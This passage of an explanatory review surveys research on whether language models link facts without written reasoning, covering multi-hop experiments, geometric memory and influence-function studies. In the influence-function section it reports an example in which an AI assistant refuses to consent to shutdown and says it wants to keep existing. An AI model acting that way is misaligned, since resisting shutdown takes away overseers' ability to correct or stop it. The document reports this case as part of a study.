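Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about up to 250,000 invented people and measured how much each model had learned. Without written reasoning, the results best fit a model that stores two copies of the facts. With chain of thought, the results were closer to one copy, since the model can write down an intermediate answer, such as the name of a person's mother, and then use the same facts again to look her up.

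The models' errors also suggest that they store two copies of facts. Without CoT, a model could answer a new combination only if it had been trained on other questions that used the first fact as a first hop and the second fact as a second hop. Learning both facts from single-hop questions was not enough. The evidence for two copies is indirect. The single-hop models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and the researchers couldn't find the bridge entity in the hidden states, even in models that combined facts successfully.

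If this is right, a larger model could link more facts than a smaller one that recalls them equally well, because it has room for the extra copies. Three hops would need three copies, so the storage needed would grow in proportion to the number of hops. Of the explanations from these experiments, this one most clearly shows how size could matter.

But having enough capacity didn't guarantee that a model would learn to combine facts. When each person had only four relations, small models never did. They memorized the two-hop answers one by one, although combining facts would have worked better and used less capacity. The memorized answers had filled their capacity, so they couldn't learn the single facts without forgetting some of those answers.

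### Data and depth for longer chains

Unlike Wang's team, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) separated rules by length in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small from scratch on profiles of invented people, with facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test questions used new combinations of the same facts. The larger of their two datasets had 500 people and 20 relations.

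| Hops | Training questions used | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 million | 12.5% |

With these amounts, the model answered at least 94% of new questions correctly. With half as many, it answered only about 5% of the three-hop questions and 6% of the four-hop ones correctly. The researchers didn't look for the minimum number for two hops. In the smaller set, with 250 people and 10 relations, the model needed 20,000 questions for three hops and 80,000 for four.

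The number of questions rises steeply because each extra hop multiplies the possible combinations of relations by 20. Chain length matters less. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

They then repeated the test on the smaller set with GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which has about 770 million parameters, roughly six times as many as GPT-2 small. Both needed as many questions as the small model. With 8,000 three-hop questions, which was too few, accuracy was 13% for the small model, 14% for medium and 22% for large, which hints that size helps when data is short. However, the researchers trained each larger model only once per setting, and each amount of data they tried was at least twice the previous one, so they could easily have missed a one-third reduction in the number of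 questions needed.

Changing the order of the questions helped much more. Training the model on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from 2 million to 100,000. Even counting the 132,000 shorter questions, the model needed only about a ninth of the data. Mixing all the questions together from the start helped only a little.

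Depth did matter up to a point. Yao and colleagues varied the number of layers in a preliminary test on the smaller set, with enough data for the 12-layer model to succeed:

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Three layers were enough for two hops, four layers for three hops, and four or five layers for four hops. This fits the results from inside the 12-layer model, where swapping the first bridge entity for another had the most effect in layer 1, swapping the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and swapping later ones mattered in higher layers.

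They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of layers L must grow with the number of hops k:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens. For GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The table therefore provides much better evidence than the theorem does that practical models need depth.

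Modern models have dozens of layers, far more than these tests required. GPT-2 large has 36, but they didn't reduce the amount of data it needed. Like the study by Csordás and colleagues, these results suggest that models don't automatically use extra layers to make extra hops.

Yao and colleagues gave their models plenty of practice at combining facts about the people in the test. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, models trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people, but one group never appeared in two-hop training text. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters answered 93% to 94% of single-hop questions about this group, but only 1% of two-hop questions at every size. For people who had appeared in two-hop text, the smallest model reached 76% on questions it hadn't practiced. More practice on one group may not help with others. In *Latent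 Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), doubling the number of two-hop sentences improved accuracy on questions like those in training but not on questions from outside that range.

### Two hops at 8 billion parameters

The largest controlled comparison uses ordinary web text instead of invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens from the same collection of text. In the two-hop test, the prompt states the birth years of three people and then matches each of them with a new person of the same age. The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people. The prompt contains all the facts, so the model doesn't have to remember any.

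With three years to choose from, guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Every model with 1.3 or 3 billion parameters scored within 5 percentage points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers (the standard design for language models) reached about 50%, but most of their lead disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference.

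A score of 50% could mean that the model followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise:

0.25 + 0.75 × 33.3% = 50%

The result could also mean that the model usually ruled out one of the three years and guessed between the other two. In either case, the smaller models did worse on the same web data, which is some evidence that size helps. But the 8-billion-parameter models also used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so size wasn't quite the only difference.

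But in tests by Detkov and colleagues, the much larger models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron made every two-hop link when the prompt supplied the facts. Those models also had post-training, so their success doesn't show how many parameters the skill requires. It probably doesn't require many if the training text is suitable. Allen-Zhu reports that transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow chains of facts in a prompt when their training text contained many examples. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in training, but expects that larger models may learn the skill from web text without them.

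### Reaching distant items without taking every step

A model can connect the ends of a chain without following it one fact at a time. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small models on networks of points joined by arrows. The prompt listed the arrows, and the model had to choose the next point on a path to a goal. A six-layer model learned to do this almost perfectly for goals up to 20 steps away.

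It did this by working on all the points at once. After one layer, the model might have recorded that point 1 leads to point 3 and that point 3 leads to point 5. The next layer can combine these into a link from point 1 to point 5, so the distance covered can double with each layer. In Yao and colleagues' models, by contrast, each hop took about a layer. A likely reason is that a model can store partial results at the tokens of a fact in the prompt, but has nowhere to store them for a fact in its parameters until it looks that fact up.

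Saparov and colleagues trained models of widely varying sizes to search networks of up to 31 points and found no clear relation between a model's size and the amount of training it needed. Search was harder to learn on networks with more points. The researchers say much larger models might behave differently.

Size did help in a related experiment where the models had to learn the network during training. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained models on pairs of points, each labelled "yes" or "no" for whether a path led from one to the other, then tested them on pairs they hadn't seen. All the models had four layers, but their embeddings ranged from 32 to 1,024 numbers per point. Larger models did increasingly well on new pairs when the points formed a grid, but size brought no comparable improvement when they formed ten separate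 chains. Adding points helped more than adding parameters, both for grids with more dimensions and for networks with many chains.

Grids are easier because a model can compare coordinates instead of searching for a path. Suppose each point has two coordinates and every arrow raises one of them by 1. There must be a path from (2, 3) to (5, 4) because neither coordinate goes down, but there is none to (5, 1) because the second coordinate is lower. The comparison would be just as easy for a path of 40 steps as for the four steps to (5, 4).

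This experiment comes closer than the others to testing what people mean by associative reach. A wider model could link distant items without internal steps if it had learned where each item belongs in some overall arrangement. Causes and effects among broad concepts might form such an arrangement, at least in part, but they may instead form a tangle of separate chains. Roy and Saparov's training data also explicitly included links between many distant pairs, so their models were filling gaps in a pattern rather than learning on their own that long-range links exist.

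### From artificial graphs to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues warn that their results don't apply directly to models trained on large collections of text. Their items were unrelated because they were made of random numbers, but real words are often related in meaning. What a model learns about coups, for example, can help it understand riots. The researchers expect this overlap to reduce the number of parameters needed, so 124 parameters per bit is probably too high for ordinary language.

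The amount of practice at combining facts is harder to compare with ordinary training. Yao and colleagues' models saw up to 2 million questions that required it, while the held-out people in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* appeared in no such questions in training. Ordinary text is somewhere in between. A biography may name a singer's mother a few lines after mentioning a song, which gives the model some reason to connect the two. The study leaves open whether such passages can replace explicit two-hop examples.

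The range of sizes is also narrow. GPT-2 large has six times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, whereas the largest Llama 3 model that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested has about 400 times as many as the smallest. Latent composability roughly doubled over that 400-fold range. A similar effect could be too small to notice over a sixfold range, particularly if the comparison checks only whether a model passes 80%.

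Some findings from small artificial tasks carry over to larger models trained on web text. Allen-Zhu used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to predict which network designs would work best, and several of those predictions held at up to 8 billion parameters. But the predictions were about network design, not size. Those about combining facts could not be confirmed because the web-trained models did so badly on the two-hop test.

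*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* argues that adding parameters cannot make up for a lack of practice. This may be true of the paper's invented people but is hard to apply to frontier models. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, most of which joined unrelated facts. Either ordinary text contains enough practice to teach a general skill, or larger models need less practice than GPT-2 does.

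## Linking facts that never appeared together in training

The strictest test of associative reach uses items that never appeared together in a model's training data. The model is trained on examples that link A with B and B with C, but never A with C, and then has to get from A to C without writing B. The co-occurrence filter in SOCRATES only approximates this condition. To be sure that A and C never appeared together, researchers have to choose the training examples themselves.

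### What neighbors reveal about distant items

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argued in *Why think step by step?* that written reasoning helps because training text is local: each document covers a few closely related things. Encyclopedia articles on France name Paris as the capital, and articles on Paris describe its climate, but articles on France rarely mention the climate of Paris. A model can learn both facts with little direct evidence of how they connect.

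Three yes-or-no statements show the problem. Let A be "there is unrest", B "the government fears being overthrown" and C "the military budget rises". Suppose that each is true half the time, that B agrees with A 90% of the time, that C agrees with B 90% of the time, and that A affects C only through B. These numbers are invented. Then

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

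Now suppose a model trains only on neighboring pairs, A with B and B with C. In Prystawski and colleagues' theorem, the model's estimate for a pair it has seen lies somewhere between the true probability and an even split. For a pair it has never seen, the estimate is exactly an even split. If the estimates for seen pairs are nine parts truth and one part even split, the example comes out like this:

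| Probability | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B, given A | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| C, given B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| C, given not B | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| C, given A, going through B | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| C, given A, directly | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The direct estimate is off by 32 points, and the estimate through B is off by 6. The theorem shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the estimate through intermediate steps has the smaller error for chains of any length.

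One important assumption of the theorem is that the model can set the probability for each pair separately, so nothing it learns about A and B affects its estimate for A and C. A real network uses the same parameters for every pair. What it learns about neighbors could therefore change its predictions about distant items, but we can't tell from the theorem whether it does.

The example also shows that the two ends of a long chain may be only weakly related. With links this strong, A raises the probability of the last item in the chain from 50% to 82% over two links, to 76% over three, and to 55% over ten. A model that treats the ends of a long chain of loose causes as nearly unrelated may therefore be right.

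To test the idea on real neural networks, Prystawski and colleagues generated ten random systems, each with 100 yes-or-no variables, and trained small transformers on a million samples from each. Each sample listed the values of some variables that were close together in the system. The researchers held out 25 strongly related pairs per system, so the two variables in a pair never appeared in the same sample.

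For related pairs that did appear together, the models' direct estimates were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of about 0.004. For the held-out pairs, direct estimates were clearly worse than those made after the model wrote values for the variables in between. Writing values for irrelevant variables didn't help. A model trained on local samples and using written steps performed as well after about 200 million tokens as a model trained on nearly all the variables at once, including the held-out pairs, did after about 650 million.

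Even in direct estimates, the networks seem to have partly linked variables they had never seen together. A model that ignored the given variable would predict the target's overall frequency. For the held-out pairs, the average squared difference from that frequency was 0.115 for direct estimates, compared with 0.134 for estimates that used the best intermediate steps. Some of the 0.115 difference could be error.

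The results were very similar for models with 4.5 million to 87 million parameters. However, these models are all tiny, and they had no other knowledge to draw on because the variables had names like X42.

### Invented spouses and birthplaces

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran the same kind of test on full-sized language models. They taught the models invented facts through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models would then be asked where Russ's spouse was born.

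The researchers made up 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning, to train the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the two single facts, in separate documents, each worded 30 ways. The researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

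Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all four scored at chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could see the probabilities, the right city was no more likely than a city picked at random from the other answers. Because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored at chance, comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of model size.

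The timing explanation from *Hopping Too Late* can't account for this failure by itself. If each fact were stored in a random layer, the first would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 store the facts in the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy didn't improve. The test was imperfect because the staged training weakened the model's recall of single facts.

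The results changed when the researchers changed where the facts came from.

| Source of the two facts | Two-hop answers without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from ordinary training | About 20% correct |

A model that succeeds when both facts share a document may not be combining them. Balesni and colleagues point out that when "Russ is married to Hay" is deliberately placed just before "Hay was born in Showing", the model can learn from the co-occurrence that "Showing" tends to follow "Russ". Adding a sentence or two about the couple's height and hobbies between the facts did not lower accuracy, but adding facts about three other couples did, and facts about ten lowered it to chance. Even then, the right answer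 stayed somewhat more probable than a random one, so a shared document may leave an association that is too weak to produce the answer.

Models can also have trouble combining facts that are in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting facts. A three-layer transformer trained on such problems guessed for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. The newer models in Detkov and colleagues' study coped with such distractions.

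The last row of the table is the best evidence that a model can link A to C without having seen them together. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favorite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and then asked who created Nadia's favorite programming language. No document links Nadia to Martin Odersky, who created Scala. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If all those correct answers were to questions whose real fact it knew, its latent composability was about 31%. The model may have been able to guess a few answers from names, since one set has Nadia born in Finland and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, but her name wouldn't help it guess who created Scala.

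### From a curse to a set of lessons

*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the first version of the study, reached a much more negative conclusion. The researchers reported the complete failure with separate documents and suggested that it might be a fundamental limitation of language models. They also tested nine commercial and open models on real facts. Without written reasoning, the models got no answers right in more than half of the question categories. The researchers took their results to mean that models have no general ability to combine facts internally and succeed mainly where people have already put the facts together.

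The earlier version of the study did not include the experiment with one real fact. After adding it, the researchers concluded that models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning", and they now warn that failures in artificial experiments can be as misleading as successes that come from shortcuts. The revised study also tests 19 models on real facts, including GPT-4.5, which OpenAI said was better at drawing connections. The gap between answers with and without written reasoning "may be reducing with model scale", but the researchers caution that models may have memorized some of the answers and say it remains unclear how the ability depends on size.

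### Why a model can state a fact without using it

Balesni and colleagues guess that models struggle to link these facts because the middle item has to play two roles. A model learns to produce "Hay" as output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as input when it learns where Hay was born. The form the network uses internally to produce a name may be useless for looking up facts about the person. Writing the name down solves the problem because the output then becomes input.

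*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) supports this guess with a very small change to artificial training data. The added examples map each middle item to itself, so the input "Hay" has the output "Hay". With these examples, models combined facts they had failed to combine before.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked for the mismatch in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Shi fine-tuned the models on new attributes for real people, such as a different citizenship, and then asked about the consequences. A model that has learned that someone is now a citizen of Japan can correctly give that citizenship, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the old country's leader. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Shi compared the hidden state at the end of "the country she is a citizen of" with the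 model's states for the old and new countries. Late in the network, where the second hop finishes using that hidden state, it was closer to the new country's state in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning.

When Shi replaced that one hidden state with the model's own state for the new country, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%, so the second hop evidently still worked. Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the hidden state toward the model's state when it reads "This is about Japan". The training used no two-hop questions. On Balesni and colleagues' test with one invented and one real fact, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. It scored 67% when the question named the middle item.

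The study includes two sizes of Qwen 2.5, so readers can compare the effect of more parameters with the effect of storing facts differently.

| Two-hop questions answered | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no fine-tuning | 54% | 61% |
| New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 38% |
| New facts, Shi's method | 71% | 78% |

Doubling the model's size added 7 or 8 points in every row, while changing how the model stored the new fact added about 40. The test had 213 questions, so a 7-point gain in any single row could be chance, and the rows share questions, so they aren't independent tests. The table is still consistent with a modest benefit from size. It also means that the zero scores on invented facts are a poor guide to what larger models can do with facts from ordinary training.

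### Sending the middle item through the same layers again

Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because models trained from scratch fail similarly. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts and 273,600 two-hop examples. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-hop examples, so the model learned these facts but was never trained to combine them.

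The model eventually answered every new question that joined two practiced facts. It also made clear progress when only the first fact was unpracticed. When the second fact was unpracticed, it stayed near chance no matter how long it trained.

The researchers traced this to differences in what the layers do. When the model answers a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the middle item, and the upper layers then have to look up a fact about it. They can do this only for facts they were trained to retrieve in that position. Johnston and colleagues' evidence that models store a second copy of each fact is consistent with this explanation.

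If the upper layers lack the fact, one remedy is to give them the same parameters as the lower layers. The looped version of the model does this with its top four and bottom four layers, so the hidden states go through the same four layers twice. It correctly answered 97% of questions with an unpracticed second fact and 84% of those where both facts were unpracticed. On sentences based on Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

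The looped model made links that the original couldn't, with about half as many layer parameters. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the looped design more trainable layers, its results improved substantially. More parameters seem to help once the design lets the model use a fact at either hop.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* used a harder test, set in an artificial world with two separate groups of 500 items. The models learned 5,000 facts about each group, but the two-hop training sentences covered only the first. Neither an ordinary eight-layer transformer with 6.6 million parameters nor a plain looped model with 3.4 million ever answered more than 1.2% of two-hop questions about the second group correctly.

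That seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' success with a loop. The results probably differ because their training data had about seven two-hop examples for each practiced fact, while this study's main experiments had two.

A family of looped designs called Baton did much better with the same data. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction for the middle item into that word's embedding and makes the embedding available to the second pass. This resembles writing the word down, except that no text appears. When the researchers trained the models to predict only the final answer of each sentence, two of the three Baton designs reached 98% to 100% on the second group.

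Language models, however, train on every token, which made the task much harder. In a sentence that begins "Bob's mother's", the next word might be "boss". Training on that word teaches the network to predict "boss" at the point where it would need to work out who the mother is. The simplest Baton design got nothing right under this kind of training. When the researchers stopped training it to predict that word, its accuracy reached 81% to 98% but later collapsed.

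The best design does the extra computation in a separate stream that isn't trained to predict the next word. When it was trained on every token, its two-hop accuracy peaked at 78% on average, but by the end of training it ranged from 14% to 86% across six runs. The models still recalled both facts while their two-hop accuracy was falling, so worse recall doesn't explain the decline. The researchers traced the decline to the second hop. They removed the parts of the training signal that reflect incidental details of the training sentences, which raised the average peak to 93% but didn't prevent the decline.

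These models have a few million parameters and a vocabulary of invented tokens, so the decline may not occur in large models. If the reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer are right, OpenAI has at least found a way to train such a design on ordinary text. The experiments show that two models can learn the same facts and recall them equally well but differ completely in whether they link A to C, and that the model with more parameters can be the one that fails.

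### Storing facts as positions

In all of these experiments, the model has to get from A to B and then from B to C, even if it doesn't write out the steps. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) describe a way for a model to compare A and C directly. Of the known mechanisms, this is the most favorable to the claim that larger models link more distant concepts.

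They contrast two ways to memorize which items go together. One is a lookup table. Each item u has an arbitrary embedding Φ(u), and a separate matrix W records the pairs:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The score is high if u and v appeared together in training and near zero otherwise. The other way, which they call geometric memory, needs no table because the embeddings themselves hold the information:

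score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Items that go together must now have similar embeddings, which also affects pairs that never appeared together. For example, four items in a chain, A–B–C–D, could be represented by arrows of length 1, each turned 30 degrees from the one before.

| Pair | Seen together in training | Lookup table | Geometric memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 0.87 |
| A and C | No | 0 | 0.50 |
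| A and D | No | 0 | 0.00 |

The lookup table treats C and D as equally unrelated to A. With the arrows, C is closer to A than D is, although no training example contained this fact. A real network can fall outside Prystawski and colleagues' theorem in this way, because the theorem treats the estimate for A and C as independent of everything else.

To find out whether transformers do this, the researchers used a star-shaped graph, in which many separate arms of equal length run outward from one central point. The model memorizes the graph one connection at a time and also trains on some complete paths from the center to the tip of an arm. In the test, it gets the tip of an arm whose complete path was not in the training data and has to write out the path from the center.

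Only the first step away from the center is hard, because each point after that has a single successor, which the model has memorized. To choose the first step, the model has to identify which arm leads to the given tip. With 1,000 arms of six steps each, a model using a lookup table would have to trace the arm backward from the tip internally before writing anything. It would also have to learn this without any feedback on the steps in between, which the researchers argue should become exponentially harder as the arms get longer. If the points on one arm have similar embeddings, the model can instead pick the first step that best matches the tip, which takes one comparison regardless of the arm's length.

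A mid-sized GPT-style transformer trained from scratch learned the task even on very large memorized graphs, and so did Mamba, a different kind of network. The same kinds of model fail even on small graphs when the prompt supplies a new star graph each time. In other experiments, models have usually been much better at combining facts in the prompt than facts from memory. This result probably differs because a memorized graph stays the same throughout training, which gives the model time to arrange the graph's points.

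On large graphs, the model succeeded only when it memorized each connection in both directions, and the researchers got the most stable results with pause tokens, a kind of filler. Ordinary text often describes a relation in both directions, but not reliably.

Whether larger models have better geometric memory is an open question. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that models arrange their embeddings neatly even when a lookup table would be just as compact, and even when nothing limits the model's capacity. They therefore argue against the idea that small models do this because they lack room for a lookup table. Large models might do it because their embeddings have more dimensions, but the effect of width is less clear. Width helped Roy and Saparov's models on grids, but not to a similar degree on separate chains. The chain result doesn't directly conflict with the star result, because a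 star's chains meet in the middle and the star model trained on complete paths.

The model's design also seems to matter. Node2Vec, a much simpler method with no intermediate layers to hold a lookup table, produced a cleaner arrangement than the transformer. A transformer apparently mixes the two kinds of memory, and it may use some of its capacity to store pairwise associations, which don't extend to new pairs.

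So far, the evidence comes from artificial graphs. Geometric memory is also approximate, and the researchers warn that it could produce false associations. These would make an answer about a birth year wrong but matter less for loose links between broad concepts. Closeness also wouldn't show which concept causes the other.

Geometric memory also makes semantic distance harder to measure. Embeddings can place two words close together because they appear near the same other words, even if the two never appear side by side. If a model links concepts through a similar arrangement, the pairs it links most easily will tend to be those that are already close in the embeddings. A fair test of whether larger models link more distant concepts would have to set the distances in advance, using a measure that doesn't come from the models being compared.

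## Which training documents small and large models draw on

Researchers don't control which concepts appear together in ordinary training text, so they can't repeat the invented-fact experiments on a full training corpus. But they can estimate which training documents made a given answer more likely. If larger models link more distant concepts, their answers might depend more on documents that share a theme with the question and less on documents that share only its wording.

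### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to train the model twice, with and without an extra copy of the document. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. An influence function, a technique from statistics, estimates the effect from the finished model:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the log probability of the answer, given the question. L is the loss on the document, or how badly the model predicts its text. The symbol ∇ means the slope, or how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters move. The sharper the curve, the less a single document can shift the parameters.

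Suppose a model has only one parameter. Raising it lowers the loss on a document at a rate of 2 and raises the log probability of the answer at a rate of 3, and the curvature of the loss on the other data is 4. The document's influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. If the curvature were ten times as large, the influence would be 0.15. A document therefore has a large influence when learning it and giving the answer require the same change in the parameters, and that change does little to raise the loss on the other data.

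For a model with billions of parameters, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

### From shared wording to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, compared four Anthropic research models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most of their results, they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each (about 5 billion tokens), a fraction of the training data.

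In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One passage, about Israeli politics, argued that a government without a majority had no right to "continue existing".

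For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal is lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The two passages shared few words with the exchange, but both were about someone whose existence might soon end.

Other answers showed a similar change. The table gives one influential passage for each model, with its influence score.

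| Answer | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment about parody that contains "race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on preventing a cleaning robot from doing damage (0.126) |
| The number of clips a girl sold in two months | A legal text about clips on an elevator (0.411) | An explanation of averages, using numbers of friends (0.081) |
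| A joke about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions (2.570) | A satire about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |
| Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | A textbook passage on the index (0.122) | Study notes on economic growth that mention the index (0.055) |

A score of 1 means one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. So the comment about parody would nearly double the small model's probability of giving that exact refusal, and the robot article would raise the large model's by about 13%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the models learned such answers from many passages that each contributed a little.

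The inflation example is an exception to the trend. For simple facts, models of every size drew on documents that contained the fact, and for famous quotations they drew on near-identical copies. Larger models relied more on shared themes mainly when no document was likely to state the answer.

The researchers also translated two of the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the English passages that most influenced the originals also influenced the translations. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and increased with model size. This is probably the study's best evidence that larger models generalize more abstractly, because English passages share almost no wording with Korean text.

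But even the largest model was sensitive to word order. For a question about the first US president, influential passages mentioned the office before they mentioned George Washington. The researchers then wrote passages about a fictional president, Zorald Pfaff. Passages that put the name before the office had much less influence, and the remaining influence seemed to come from the name alone. The researchers' explanation is that the lower layers represent words the model has read and the upper layers represent words it is about to predict, which resembles Balesni and colleagues' guess about invented facts. If the effect extends to broad concepts, a document that discusses defense spending before social instability might do little to help a model get from instability to spending.

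### Limits of the influence estimates

The trend might partly reflect how well each model predicted the chosen answers. A model larger than any of the four wrote many of them, so the 810-million-parameter model probably gave them very low probabilities. When a model gives the word "Nickelback" a very low probability, a passage containing it can have a large influence, whatever the passage is about. The largest model may already have given the words a reasonable probability, so passages with a similar theme could matter more.

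The comparison of the smallest and largest models also relies on about eight main examples, and the researchers chose some of the passages to illustrate a point. For the question about clips, they skipped five of the small model's passages because these just repeated words such as "add", and showed the large model's second most influential passage. They may also have missed more influential passages in the part of the corpus they didn't search, but that would affect all four models, so it is less likely to explain the trend.

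The formula may also miss learning that requires several parts of the network to change together, as combining facts might, because it estimates the effect of a small change near the final parameters. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a slower calculation of the same local effect, but not against full retraining. They also left out the parameters that move information between tokens. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior.

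Later work only partly supports the size trend. *Under the Influence* (2026) used small GPT-2 models to study grammar. For sentences with words such as "herself", more of the influential examples had related but different structures as scale increased. That fits the earlier result, but the study used one architecture and trained each model only once. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared six sizes of Pythia and found broadly similar patterns during training. Individual examples tended to have weaker effects in larger models, possibly in part because learning rates differed. The lower scores for the 52-billion-parameter model therefore don't necessarily mean it combined more sources.

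For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), researchers trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed to check their influence estimates. The paper cites a finding that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. This doesn't contradict Grosse and colleagues, because two models can benefit from broadly the same documents even if the few that help most differ.

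Even a perfectly accurate influence score would measure what the model learned from, not how it answers a question. The desert story may have taught the largest model how characters talk when they want to live, and the model could then apply that to an AI character. It still might not connect thirst with computer shutdowns if someone asked about them.

The same problem would arise with social instability and defense spending. Suppose a story about a king who pays his guards more during a riot made a model more likely to answer "defense spending" when asked about unrest. The model would have learned something fairly general from the story. But it might also have been trained on an economics paper that states the link directly, and the story's influence score wouldn't show whether the model could make the link without that paper. To find out, researchers could train models of several sizes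 on text with every direct statement of the link removed, then ask them the question.

### Working out an unnamed city

Fine-tuning makes a similar experiment practical, because researchers can choose examples that imply a fact but never state it. In one task from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024), the examples gave distances and directions between known cities and "City 50337", which stood for Paris. One distance narrows the possible locations to a circle around a known city, and a few such circles cross near a single point. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away and added random errors of up to 200 kilometers. They hid five cities this way, with about 5,000 examples for each.

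The fine-tuned models then answered questions about the hidden cities without CoT. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When it had to pick a local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%. No training example had linked the city's code to its name, country or food.

But GPT-3.5 probably worked out the city during fine-tuning rather than by combining the distances when it answered. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model did no better than its baseline. If so, "City 50337" could serve as another name for Paris after fine-tuning, and a question about its food would be no harder than the same question about Paris. The experiment shows that training can create a link that no document states, which is different from making a long chain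 of links when answering.

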